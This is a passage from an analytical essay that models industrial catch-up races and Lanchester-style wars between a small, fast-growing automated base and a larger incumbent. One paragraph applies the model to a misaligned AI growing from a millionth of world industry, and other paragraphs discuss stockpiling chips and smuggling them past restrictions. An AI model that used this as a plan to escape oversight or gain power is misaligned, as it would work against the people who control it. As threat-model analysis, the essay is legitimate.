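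A simple model shows how minimum scale affects growth. Let F be the value of all the plants a base must own before it can do without suppliers, and suppose that at first they are so much larger than it needs that they add almost nothing to its growth. Then only the rest of its capital K reproduces:

dK/dt = g × (K − F)

A base of size K grows at a rate of *g* × (1 − F/K), which is zero when K equals F and approaches *g* as the base gets larger. Because of this slow start, the base always remains smaller than if it had grown at rate *g* from the beginning.

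| Starting capital, compared with F | Initial growth rate, compared with *g* | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% | 3.5 |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 80% | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 90% | 0.2 |

A base with twice the minimum therefore loses only one doubling. A base below the minimum can't grow by itself, however well its other factories work.

### Ways of needing less

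Older chips would reduce F. Metzger and colleagues plan to use chips with fewer transistors than the best on Earth, and they think these would be adequate for lunar machinery. An automated base also needs chips to run its AI, and older ones would make that computing more expensive. Data centres account for about 0.5% of output in Binder's automated economy. If older chips made computing 100 times as expensive, total costs would rise by very roughly half, and a one-year doubling time would lengthen to about 18 months. If they made it 1,000 times as expensive, the doubling time would be about six years. These figures leave out the extra electricity that older chips use.

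Simpler products would also help. Metzger and colleagues suggest machines that need few miniaturised components, and casting parts in moulds instead of printing each one. They would make all the chips in one laboratory, larger than the industry needs at first, and send them to other sites. That makes economic sense, but in a war, destroying that laboratory could stop growth everywhere.

Chips are easier to stockpile than most goods because they are small and light. A challenger could buy several years' supply before anyone restricted sales, although each further doubling requires a stockpile about twice as large. It could also buy through third countries. If smugglers charged three times the normal price for the 5% of capital that the base imports, its doubling time would rise only from 12 months to about 13. Smuggling enough would be harder than paying for it, because the amount needed would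 double every year and large shipments are easier to notice.

Molecular manufacturing, which would build machines from individual atoms, might remove the problem of scale. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a proposed microscopic arm, which nobody has built, could process its own mass of material in about four seconds, whereas a chip-making machine takes 24 days to produce its own mass in chips.

### How large is large enough?

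Freitas and Gilbreath wrote in 1982 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and neither later designs nor demonstrations have established it. The 100-ton seed was what engineers thought might be possible with simple products and the chips of their time. No country is self-sufficient today, but that doesn't prove the minimum is as large as the world economy, because small countries may find trade cheaper than making everything themselves.

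Two invented values for F show how much this uncertainty matters. If the essential plants cost $500 billion, a base would need about $1 trillion of capital to lose only one doubling. It would start 34 times smaller than an incumbent with the $34 trillion that Binder counts for the United States. If it doubled every year and the incumbent every 20 years, it would catch up in about six and a half years, including the lost doubling. If older chips and simpler machines brought F down to $10 billion, a base could start with $20 billion, but it would be 1,700 times smaller than the incumbent and would need about 12 years to catch up.

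A reasonable guess is that a base cut off from trade would need hundreds of billions to a few trillion dollars of capital before it could double at anything like the national rate. If industrial capital is proportional to economic output, Britain has about $4 trillion of it, so the base would need a substantial part of the industrial capital of a medium-sized industrial country. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and by more if AI found much simpler ways to make chips.

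A smaller base could still grow quickly while others traded with it. The 21-year catch-up time calculated earlier for a misaligned AI that starts with a millionth of the incumbent's industry therefore assumes either that suppliers keep selling to it for many years or that it finds a way to make chips on a very small scale.

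## Why would the smaller base grow faster, and could the incumbent match it?

A smaller base might double faster because it reinvests more of its output, builds with fewer legal delays or has cheaper machine labour. The incumbent could adopt most of these practices once it saw them working, so the smaller base's advantage might last only a few years. The incumbent would also have an advantage if bases grow faster as they get larger.

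### Where a difference in growth rates could come from

The table applies the catch-up formula to a challenger that starts at a tenth of the incumbent's size. The doubling times come from Binder's growth rates for an automated economy, except for an incumbent without automation, which is assumed to double every 20 years.

| Difference between the two sides | Challenger doubles in | Incumbent doubles in | Catch-up time |
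|---|---|---|---|
| Only the challenger automates | 12 months | 20 years | 3.5 years |
| The incumbent's robots and computing cost ten times as much | 11 months | 18 months | 7.0 years |
| The challenger reinvests everything, the incumbent half | 12 months | 20 months | 8.3 years |
| New buildings come into use after an average of three months for the challenger and two years for the incumbent | 12 months | 17 months | 10.5 years |

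**Reinvestment.** In Binder's estimates, reinvesting everything instead of half shortens the doubling time from 20 months to about a year.

Economists use a number, σ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a planner who cares about the future almost as much as the present should save about 1/σ of output. Most estimates of σ lie between 1 and 2, so the planner would save between half of output and all of it. Two governments that both followed their citizens' preferences could therefore differ about twofold in growth rate, but not tenfold.

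A government might ignore those preferences. Binder expects citizens to have less influence over their rulers after automation, because rulers would no longer need them as taxpayers or soldiers. Such a government could hold down consumption for years. But an incumbent that felt threatened could also consume less, and Binder thinks competition would push everyone who controls the machines to reinvest most of the output. The danger of war could, however, discourage saving, because a factory is worth less to its owner if it may be destroyed.

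**Legal limits.** A ban on automation in the incumbent's territory would create the largest gap in the table. Binder argues that bans would be hard to sustain. If one American state banned the robots, builders would go to the state next door, and if the United States banned them while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. A legislature can repeal a ban quickly, but it can't recover the years of growth lost under it. The last row shows that slow building permits make less difference, though they might be harder to abolish because many separate authorities issue them.

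**Better AI.** Once AI can do all the work at a reasonable cost, making the AI cheaper hardly affects growth. In Binder's calculation for plants staffed around the clock, free labour raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. A challenger with that advantage alone would need 38 years to catch up from a tenth of the incumbent's size. Better AI could help much more by designing better machines or faster ways to build, but the incumbent might copy these improvements.

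It is also unclear why a small state would have the better AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who thinks a small country could outgrow the world, gave the hypothetical example of Israel having a six-month lead in AI and 5% of the world's computing power. He withdrew it because the United States, with more than ten times as much computing power, would probably catch up quickly.

A head start multiplies the challenger's relative size once but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. A country that already has plenty of heavy industry gets a similar benefit, because it has less to convert. In the United States, primary metals make up 0.6% of output and would have to reach 6.7% in the mix of industries that grows fastest.

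The transition model described earlier gives a rough estimate of this benefit. In the model, American electricity output takes 4.9 years to grow eightfold if plants run round the clock and construction takes no time. A base that started with the right mix and doubled every year would complete almost five doublings in that time instead of three, so its growth factor would be nearly four times as large. China has more heavy industry than most countries. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but in comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* he says he would expect somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour and less equipment.

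These differences matter more in combination. Suppose the incumbent reinvested half its output, paid ten times more than the challenger for robots and computing, and waited an average of two years for its buildings. By a rough calculation, it would double about every three and a half years, and a challenger that started at a tenth of its size with none of these handicaps would catch up in about four and a half years. For that to happen, the incumbent would have to leave all three problems unfixed for most of that time.

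### What if larger bases grow faster?

Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world starts from the opposite assumption to a doubling-time race, that size itself brings speed. Once output can buy more labour, including the labour of AI researchers, a larger economy can improve its technology faster, which raises its growth rate further. He represents this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

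where Y₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. This is the solution of dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate is kY, and an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero, at time 1/(kY₀). Real output would meet physical limits first, but the formula shows which side would get there sooner.

If *k* is the same on both sides, the smaller base cannot catch up. If the incumbent is ten times as large, its output goes to infinity in a tenth of the time the challenger's would take, and by then the challenger has grown by only 11%.

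Now let the challenger have size S and constant k_S, and the incumbent size L and constant k_L. The challenger's output runs away first only if 1/(k_S × S) is less than 1/(k_L × L), which means

k_S / k_L > L / S

A challenger a tenth of the incumbent's size needs a *k* more than ten times as large to ever catch up. With fixed growth rates, by contrast, any challenger that grows faster eventually catches up.

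Since *k* multiplied by size is the starting growth rate, the condition means that the challenger must already be growing faster on the first day. If it is, acceleration helps it catch up sooner. For example, if the challenger starts at a tenth of the incumbent's size, and their starting growth rates correspond to doubling in one year and 20 years respectively, it catches up after 1.3 years instead of the 3.5 it would take at fixed rates. But acceleration also makes the challenger much more vulnerable to imitation. An incumbent that copies the challenger's methods while still ahead would only keep its lead under fixed rates, but under Davidson's equation it extends its lead, because it now has the same *k* and a larger base.

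In Davidson and Hadshar's range, the growth rate doubles as often as once every doubling of output or as rarely as once every five. If the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings of output, the challenger needs an advantage of more than (L/S)^(1/n), where the advantage is how many times as fast as the incumbent it would grow if both were the same size.

| Incumbent's size compared with the challenger's | Growth rate never changes | Doubles after 5 doublings | Doubles after 3 | Doubles after 1 |
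|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | any advantage | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | any advantage | 2.5 times | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | any advantage | 4.0 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Each of the three differences between two automated economies in the earlier table amounts to a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, and together they amount to about 3.7. Even a mild tendency for larger bases to grow faster could therefore cancel any one of them for a challenger a tenth of the incumbent's size. In the middle case, all three together would still let that challenger grow faster than the incumbent, but they would not be enough for a challenger a hundredth of the incumbent's size.

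There is little evidence that larger industrial bases grow faster with present production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a growth rate of 0.59 a year for Slovakia and 0.54 for the United States, whose economy is more than a hundred times as large. These estimates are too rough to show that Slovakia would grow faster, but a strong effect of size should be visible in them. Any growth advantage for the larger side would therefore have to come from improving technology faster, and it would last only if the smaller side could not get the same improvements.

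### Trade and dependence on suppliers

Davidson considers four objections to the idea that the largest country would outgrow the rest. Each also affects a small challenger, though not always in the same direction.

Countries that trade freely share in each other's growth, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If everyone had the same technology and the other countries traded only among themselves, they would reach runaway growth in a third of the time the United States would need, and American output would have grown by only half by then. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow everyone else.

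He thinks the United States might reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 25:75 to 200:75, the American share would be a little over 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. A small state could benefit from the same effect by joining a large bloc, but it would also help its partners grow, and one of them might be the incumbent.

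An economy that depends on foreign suppliers would lose a lot by leaving the world market, but Davidson doubts that this would stop a leader with more than half of world output. The leader could threaten to leave unless the others accepted terms that let it keep outgrowing them, since they would suffer at least as much from a break. If output were doubling every week, he says, the leader might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for dominance. A small challenger has much less bargaining power, because a break might cut it off from the only source of a part it can't make, while its suppliers would lose just one customer.

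### Could the incumbent copy the challenger's methods?

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Reproducing a technology that already works is easier than inventing it, and this advantage helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the last century. He gives recent examples from AI. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing used to answer a question, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. Buyers can take robots and chips apart, and an AI model's customers can train their own models on its answers.

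Commercial incentives would spread the technology further. An American AI company would have plenty of machine intelligence, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. The company could earn a lot by directing a German factory to make robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to be outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI. A government could forbid such sales, but it would lose income, and a rival's companies might take the business. He thinks a leader is most likely to keep its technology to itself as part of a bloc that restricts exports to its adversaries. A small group that had seized power might also keep its technology to itself.

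In a doubling-time race, the incumbent would be copying the challenger. A challenger that sells its robots to pay for imported parts gives the incumbent robots to study. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which discusses whether gradual AI progress could still give one project a decisive lead, describes the same dilemma for AI companies. A company that keeps its inventions to itself stops rivals from using them, but it loses sales and may fall behind rivals that earn money from theirs.

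Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks copying would be too slow to matter. He argues that spies during the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from an entire economy. With advanced AI, one company might hold the important ideas for only a few months or years before they gave it a decisive lead. In an exchange with Davidson, he added that people reverse-engineering a new product would still work at human speed. If the country that made it were progressing 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Human spies would also have nobody to recruit once AI systems did the secret work.

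Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with extra clues. The disagreement was mostly about who has the AI. Kokotajlo was imagining that one side had superintelligent AI and the other had human engineers, and he agreed that copying could be almost 100 times faster if both sides had superintelligent AI.

Even if the incumbent has only human engineers, Kokotajlo's argument depends on how quickly the challenger doubles. A challenger that starts at a tenth of the incumbent's size overtakes it only if the incumbent takes longer than the catch-up time to copy the challenger's factories. The catch-up time is 3.5 years if the challenger doubles every year, 20 months if it doubles every six months, and a little over three months if it doubles every month. Engineers at a large industrial power might well need more than three months to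 reproduce a new kind of robot factory. They seem less likely to need more than three years, particularly if the factories used mostly existing methods. Relying on human engineers is therefore a serious handicap for the incumbent only if industry doubles in months.

This comparison covers the time to learn the methods. The incumbent must then build the factories, and the earlier calculation of delayed imitation showed that this could take longer.

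### Would allies turn on each other afterwards?

Davidson's last objection is that a bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for its own members to split. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

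He finds two replies especially persuasive. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might hold the winners together because no smaller group among them would have a similar reason to break away. And if a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop any part of the country from splitting off. The objection is therefore most serious for a challenger made up of several states with little in common. Its members might hesitate to pool their industries if they expected one of them to dominate the others once the incumbent fell behind.

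### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has built a computer model of whether followers catch up or fall further behind. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for a lead that the economy's own workings keep widening, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

The model compares a leader and a follower on three dimensions: the quality of their AI technology (*x*), how widely they have deployed it (*z*), and how much hardware they have to run it on (*h*). Each variable is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means equality and 2.3 means a tenfold lead. Once any initial head start has ended, the gaps change according to

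dx/dt = λ_x × x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ_z × z + ρ × x − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ_h × h + μ × y

where *y* is the gap in income. The λ terms describe what each gap does by itself. A λ_x of −0.14, for example, would halve a technology lead every five years as the follower copied the leader. The other terms connect the gaps. Deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for hardware (μ). The τ term holds deployment back when there is too little hardware to support it.

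A lead can become permanent in three ways:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research enough to make λ_x positive, so the technology gap widens by itself.
- In a development flywheel, deployment and technology improve each other faster than copying erodes the lead. With ample hardware, this happens when βρ > λ_x λ_z. If both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, β and ρ need only be slightly above 0.2 each.
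- In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on computing capacity, which lets it deploy more AI and earn still more. A shortage of hardware then protects the leader instead of slowing it down.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of values. The follower moved back towards equality in only about 20% of runs. Between 39% and 62% of runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed the share of runs in which the follower caught up.

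A 100-fold gap can open in 20 years if growth rates differ by only about 0.23 a year throughout. Two automated economies that start at equal size, one doubling every year and the other every 20 months, would differ 100-fold after about 17 years if they kept growing at those rates.

Sytsma describes the results as an exploration of possible dynamics, not a forecast, and the percentages should not be read as probabilities because they depend on the range chosen for λ_x. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs account for 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Of the remaining 82 cases, 80 came from the hardware moat and two from the flywheel.

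The follower's chances of stopping a growing lead depend strongly on what is causing the lead to grow. Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with an intelligence explosion. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that matching a rival's AI models, as DeepSeek appeared to do in 2025, does not close the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

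All the simulated leaders start level or ahead on every dimension. A small challenger would probably have better technology but far less hardware, and the equations can be applied to that case too. Suppose the challenger has a tenth of the incumbent's hardware, so that *h* is −2.3, and this limits how much AI it can deploy. In Sytsma's example of an intelligence explosion, λ_x and β are both 0.1. The challenger's technology lead then grows at first only if 0.1 × *x* is greater than 0.23, which means its technology must be more than ten times as good as the incumbent's. With a smaller lead, the technology gap begins to close, because the incumbent's greater experience of running AI at scale outweighs the challenger's faster research. If experience were half as valuable, technology a little over three times as good would be enough.

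## Who wins when both sides build and destroy at the same time?

When both sides build and destroy at the same time, a faster-growing challenger wins only if it starts above a certain fraction of the incumbent's size. If the challenger doubles every year and the incumbent every two years, that fraction is about 14% when fighting is slow compared with building, and 97% when fighting is much faster. These figures come from adding growth to the Lanchester equations for losses in battle.

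### Lanchester's square and linear laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian Osipov devised the equations independently about a century ago, according to the lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*. Let x be the number of units on one side and y the number on the other. Each unit of y destroys *a* enemy units a year, and each unit of x destroys *b*. If every unit can pick out a target and move on to another once it has destroyed the first, then

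dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bx

Multiplying the first equation by bx and the second by ay makes their right-hand sides equal. It follows that

bx² − ay²

keeps the same value throughout the battle. If it starts positive, only y can run out, so x wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its attrition rate multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, imagines a red force with twice as many units as a green force whose units are each three times as effective. If red has 2,000 units and green has 1,000, red's strength is 2,000² × 1, or 4 million, and green's is 1,000² × 3, or 3 million. Red wins with 1,000 units left, the square root of the difference. But if green could fight the red units in two groups of 1,000, one after the other, it would win both fights, with 816 units left after the first and 577 after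 the second.

To win, a force needs at least √(a/b) times as many units as its enemy, where a is the rate at which each enemy unit destroys the force's units and b is the rate at which each of the force's units destroys the enemy's. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) calls this size the saturation threshold. If the two rates are equal, the larger side always wins. A side a tenth of its enemy's size needs units 100 times as effective.

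Lanchester's other law covers unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling an area where the enemy is known to be. With half as many targets in the area, the same shells hit half as many. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dx/dt = −axy

dy/dt = −bxy

Here *a* and *b* are the share of the enemy force that one unit destroys in a year. The constant quantity is now bx − ay, so a side's strength is proportional to its numbers. This is the linear law, and it reverses the result of MacKay's example. Red's strength is 2,000 and green's is 3,000, so green wins with 333 units left. A force a tenth of its enemy's size needs units only ten times as effective to match it. The same law holds if units fight one against one, because the larger side's spare units have to wait to fight.

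### Constant production

Neither law allows for new units. The simplest way to add them is to suppose that factories out of the enemy's reach deliver *p* units a year to x and *q* units a year to y, whatever happens at the front. Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, a long introduction to these equations, includes a section on the square law with reinforcements. The aimed-fire equations become

dx/dt = p − ay

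dy/dt = q − bx

To find the winner, let D be the difference √b × x − √a × y, which weighs each side's numbers by the square root of its attrition rate. Substituting the two equations gives

dD/dt = √(ab) × (D + p/√a − q/√b)

If the bracket is positive, D rises, which makes the bracket larger still, and y eventually runs out. If it is negative, x does. The line between victory and defeat is where the bracket is zero:

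√b × x + p/√a = √a × y + q/√b

If both attrition rates equal *k*, x wins when

x + p/k > y + q/k

Each side's strength is its present force plus what its factories make in 1/k years, where k is the attrition rate. That period is two years when k is 0.5 a year and about ten weeks when k is 5 a year.

Suppose a challenger has 100 units and makes 1,200 a year, while the incumbent has 1,000 and makes 600. At *k* = 0.5, the challenger's total is 2,500 and the incumbent's is 2,200. The challenger draws level after about three years and wins after five and a half. At *k* = 5, the totals are 340 and 1,120, and the incumbent wins. The outcome changes at a *k* of about 0.67. A higher *k* makes the war faster, which leaves less time for production to make up for a smaller starting force.

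### Bellany's model of stalemate

Under constant production, one side wins unless the two start exactly on the dividing line. Bellany thought that this was a poor description of the major wars of the 20th century, which tended to drag on for longer than at least one side had expected. *War Duration*, from the same set of lecture notes, works through the model he published in 1999. Each side has a ceiling on its force, C, and brings up new units in proportion to its unused capacity, which is the difference between the ceiling and its present force:

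dx/dt = ρ_x × (C_x − x) − ay

dy/dt = ρ_y × (C_y − y) − bx

The resupply rate, ρ, is the fraction of the ceiling that a side could put into the field per year if it started with almost nothing there. The war settles into a stalemate if three conditions hold:

- ρ_x × ρ_y > a × b
- ρ_x × C_x > a × C_y
- ρ_y × C_y > b × C_x

Under the first condition, the two sides together replace units fast enough to keep the balance steady. Under each of the others, one side could rebuild from nothing even against an enemy at full strength.

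For example, let the ceilings be 100 and 200, both resupply rates 1 a year and both attrition rates 0.2. All three conditions hold, and the forces settle at about 63 and 188. The smaller side survives indefinitely, although under the square law it would lose. But if the larger side cuts its opponent's resupply rate below 0.4, the second condition fails and the smaller force shrinks to zero.

Bellany also concluded that in a stalemate, a side can safely shift some effort from the front to attacking the enemy's supplies. He argued that aircraft and missiles allow such attacks before the enemy's army has lost, and that modern wars are therefore largely won off the battlefield. A stalemate can also end because one side tires of its losses first. Short wars such as the Falklands War of 1982 fit the model if distance kept both sides' resupply rates too low for a stalemate.

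The evidence for the model is thin. Bellany relied on Voevodsky's 1971 finding that, in five American wars from the Civil War to Vietnam, a nation's strength in the field rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Voevodsky found this curve for each side separately, but *War Duration* points out that the model produces it only for the two sides combined, and only if they have equal resupply rates and equal attrition rates.

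The model also fits an automated industrial base poorly. In Bellany's equations, a force gets resupplied fastest when it has lost the most, because the capacity to replace its losses is safe behind the front. In a self-replicating industry, the enemy destroys the machines that would have built the replacements.

### When only the survivors can build

Let x now be the size of the challenger's industrial base and y the size of the incumbent's. Each grows at its own rate and suffers aimed fire from the other:

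dx/dt = g_x × x − ay

dy/dt = g_y × y − bx

A "unit" is a slice of the whole base, with its share of factories, power plants and weapons. How each side divides its output between factories and weapons affects its growth and attrition rates, but here both rates stay fixed.

The winner depends only on the ratio r = x/y. By the rule for differentiating a fraction,

dr/dt = (dx/dt)/y − r × (dy/dt)/y

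and substituting the two equations gives

dr/dt = br² + Δr − a

where Δ is the challenger's growth advantage, g_x − g_y. For a very small challenger, *r* is close to zero and the right-hand side is close to −a, so the ratio falls. The right-hand side is zero at a single positive value of *r*:

r* = [−Δ + √(Δ² + 4ab)] / (2b)

When the ratio equals r*, both bases have the same growth rate after losses. Above r*, the ratio rises faster and faster until the incumbent has nothing left, while below r* the challenger disappears.

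The threshold formula and the tables below are original calculations, but parts of the method have precedents. Taylor and Parry's *Force-Ratio Considerations for Some Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* (1975) used the same type of equation, a Riccati equation, to identify the winner without solving for the size of either force. Taylor's *On the relationship between the force ratio and the instantaneous casualty‐exchange ratio* (1976) showed how to tell which side is gaining at any moment by comparing the force ratio with the ratio of the two forces' rates of change. The nearest earlier models have losses where this one has growth. For instance, in a teaching model from the Mathematical Association of America, each army loses troops to causes other than combat in proportion to its own size. Changing the sign of that term turns the loss into growth.

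The formula above agrees with a published special case. *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (Salishev, 2025) gives both sides the same proportional growth term, which drops out of the equation for the ratio. In the formula, equal growth rates make Δ zero and reduce r* to √(a/b), the ordinary square law, so r* is the same whether both bases double every month or neither grows.

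The table gives the threshold when both attrition rates equal *k*. If two bases of equal size fight at *k* = 0.5, each initially destroys the other at a rate of half its size per year.

| Attrition rate *k*, per year | Challenger doubles in 1 year, incumbent in 20 | 1 year against 2 years | 1 year against 20 months | 1 month against 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
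| 0.05 | 8% | 14% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 27% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 71% | 76% | 7% |
| 1 | 72% | 84% | 87% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% | 97% | 50% |

Faster growth is a large advantage only if fighting is slow compared with building. If both sides have the same attrition rate, the size a faster-growing challenger needs to win, relative to the incumbent, depends only on Δ/k, the growth advantage divided by the attrition rate. When the growth advantage equals the attrition rate, the challenger needs 62% of the incumbent's size. It needs about 10% if attrition is ten times slower, and 95% if attrition is ten times faster. A growth advantage that would decide a peaceful race within a few years makes almost no difference in a war that destroys most of both bases in a few months.

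The attrition rates that a small challenger can withstand are very low. Rearranging the formula for equal rates gives

k = Δ × r / (1 − r²)

A challenger that starts at a tenth of the incumbent's size and doubles every year, while the incumbent doubles every two years, wins only if *k* is below 0.035. At that rate, one unit of industry needs 29 years to destroy one unit of the enemy's. The limit is so low because ten enemy units attack each unit of the challenger's base. For a challenger a hundredth of the incumbent's size, the time needed to destroy one unit rises to nearly 290 years.

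Catch-up times that assume peace can therefore be badly misleading once a war has begun. The challenger at a tenth of the incumbent's size would catch up in 6.6 years if nobody attacked it. At *k* = 0.05, its base still grows by 18% in the first 17 months, because new building outpaces the damage. But the incumbent's base is growing too, so the damage increases every month. The challenger then starts to shrink and is destroyed after about three and a half years. If it had started at 20% of the incumbent's size, above the threshold, it would have drawn level after seven years and destroyed the incumbent after 13.

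A challenger gains a great deal if the war starts later. With the same doubling times, a challenger that starts at a tenth of the incumbent's size needs one year of peace to reach the threshold for *k* = 0.05, 5.7 years for *k* = 0.5, and 6.5 years for *k* = 5. The challenger is vulnerable only briefly if fighting is slow, but if fighting is fast, it's vulnerable until it has almost caught up.

### Is it better to take fewer losses or to inflict more?

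Under the plain square law, halving the enemy's attrition rate helps exactly as much as doubling one's own. With growth, protection is worth more than firepower to a small challenger in a slow war. When both attrition rates are small compared with Δ, the threshold is approximately

r* ≈ a/Δ

which doesn't contain the challenger's own attrition rate at all.

With doubling times of one and two years and *k* = 0.05, the threshold is 14.1%. It would fall to 7.1% if the challenger's shelters or air defences halved the incumbent's attrition rate, but only to 13.9% if the challenger's weapons became twice as destructive. The small challenger can do little damage to a much larger base, so it gains more by surviving while its factories multiply. In a fast war the two improvements are almost equally useful. At *k* = 5, the first lowers the threshold from 97% to 67%, and the second lowers it to 69%.

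These figures assume that the larger side can use its whole strength against the smaller one. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* summarises Epstein's objection that the equations have no diminishing returns, since in them crowding never limits how many units can attack at once. Fowler's chapter of arguments against the theory covers the same point. An incumbent with a thousand times the challenger's industry probably could not aim a thousand times as many weapons at a few square kilometres and have each do as much damage as the first.

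Taylor (1977), in *Optimal Commitment of Forces in Some Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, describes a correction by Helmbold that makes the larger force less efficient when the two sides are very unequal. The challenger's losses become

a × (x/y)^c × y

where *c* is zero for the square law and rises as crowding gets worse. If *c* is one half, a side needs four times as many units to do twice the damage to the same target. Adding growth to both sides, as before, gives a simple result for equal attrition rates: the new threshold is the square of the old one. The 14% at *k* = 0.05 becomes 2%, and the 71% at *k* = 0.5 becomes 51%. A challenger at a tenth of the incumbent's size could then win at any attrition rate up to about 0.12 instead of 0.035. Crowding is therefore a major source of uncertainty for small challengers, although it barely affects a very fast war between bases of similar size.

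### Unaimed fire between growing bases

With unaimed fire, the equations are

dx/dt = x × (g_x − ay)

dy/dt = y × (g_y − bx)

The challenger shrinks whenever the incumbent is larger than g_x/a, and the incumbent shrinks whenever the challenger is larger than g_y/b. If both bases are small, each can grow despite the shelling, and the winner is the one that grows large enough to stop the other first. The outcome depends on the actual sizes of the two bases as well as their ratio. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the line between victory and defeat:

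g_y × (ln X − X + 1) = g_x × (ln Y − Y + 1)

where X is bx/g_y and Y is ay/g_x. The two are either both below 1 or both above it.

For comparison with aimed fire, let *k* be the share of the enemy's base that a base of the incumbent's starting size destroys each year. The challenger's base doubles every year and the incumbent's every two years.

| *k*, per year | Threshold with aimed fire | Aimed fire with crowding (c = ½) | Unaimed fire |
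|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 83% |

Unaimed fire helps the smaller side, as it does in the ordinary linear law, but a short doubling time still gives less of an advantage when the fighting is faster.

MacKay notes that losses to unaimed fire are inversely proportional to the area over which the target spreads. A challenger could therefore halve its losses by spreading the same factories over twice as much land, though its supply lines would be longer. But *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* describes a case in which bombardment follows the square law. If the area that targets occupy is proportional to their number, their density stays constant, and each shell destroys the same number of them however many there are. This applies to a base that covers new land as it grows, adding solar panels and factories at the same density. The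 aimed-fire thresholds then apply even if nobody aims at a particular building.

A challenger would do best if it could hide while the incumbent could not. In a variant that Deitchman published in 1962, the hidden side takes losses as if from unaimed fire and the exposed side as if from aimed fire. If hiding makes each hidden fighter a thousand times as effective, ten of them can defeat 100 exposed fighters and lose only five. Small weapons might be hidden this way, but the power stations and steelworks that the challenger needs for growth would be much harder to hide.

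### How well the equations fit real battles

Researchers have tested Lanchester's laws mainly on three battles of the Second World War: Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk. The laws fit Iwo Jima best. Engel published a successful fit of the square law in 1954, and Samz supported it in 1972 with other records. In a 2022 thesis, Stymfal reported an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 for the square law on this battle, 0.94 for a logarithmic version and 0.90 for the linear law. Since all three fit well, a good fit doesn't establish that the square law is the right one.

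The other two battles fit badly. Das reviews this work in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*. Fricker found that neither law adequately described the Ardennes, and Lucas and Turkes found that no classical law consistently fitted Kursk and the Ardennes. Turkes also showed that many different variants could fit the Kursk data, which were scarce and uneven. For the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War, Hartley and Helmbold found that the square law with fixed attrition rates performed poorly unless they divided the campaign into smaller fights. Wiper, Pettit and Young obtained substantially different attrition rates for the Ardennes when they used probabilistic methods instead of ordinary curve fitting.

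Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, ran a harder test, using the figures up to each day of a battle to predict the next day's losses. Here, an R² of zero means a model does no better than guessing the average daily loss, and a negative score means it does worse.

| Forces | R² of the square law | R² of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, Kursk | −0.93 to −0.10 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
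| German, Kursk | −9.96 to −0.61 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| American, Iwo Jima | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.96 |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing which past days to use. In all three, the square law did worse than a simple average for both armies at Kursk.

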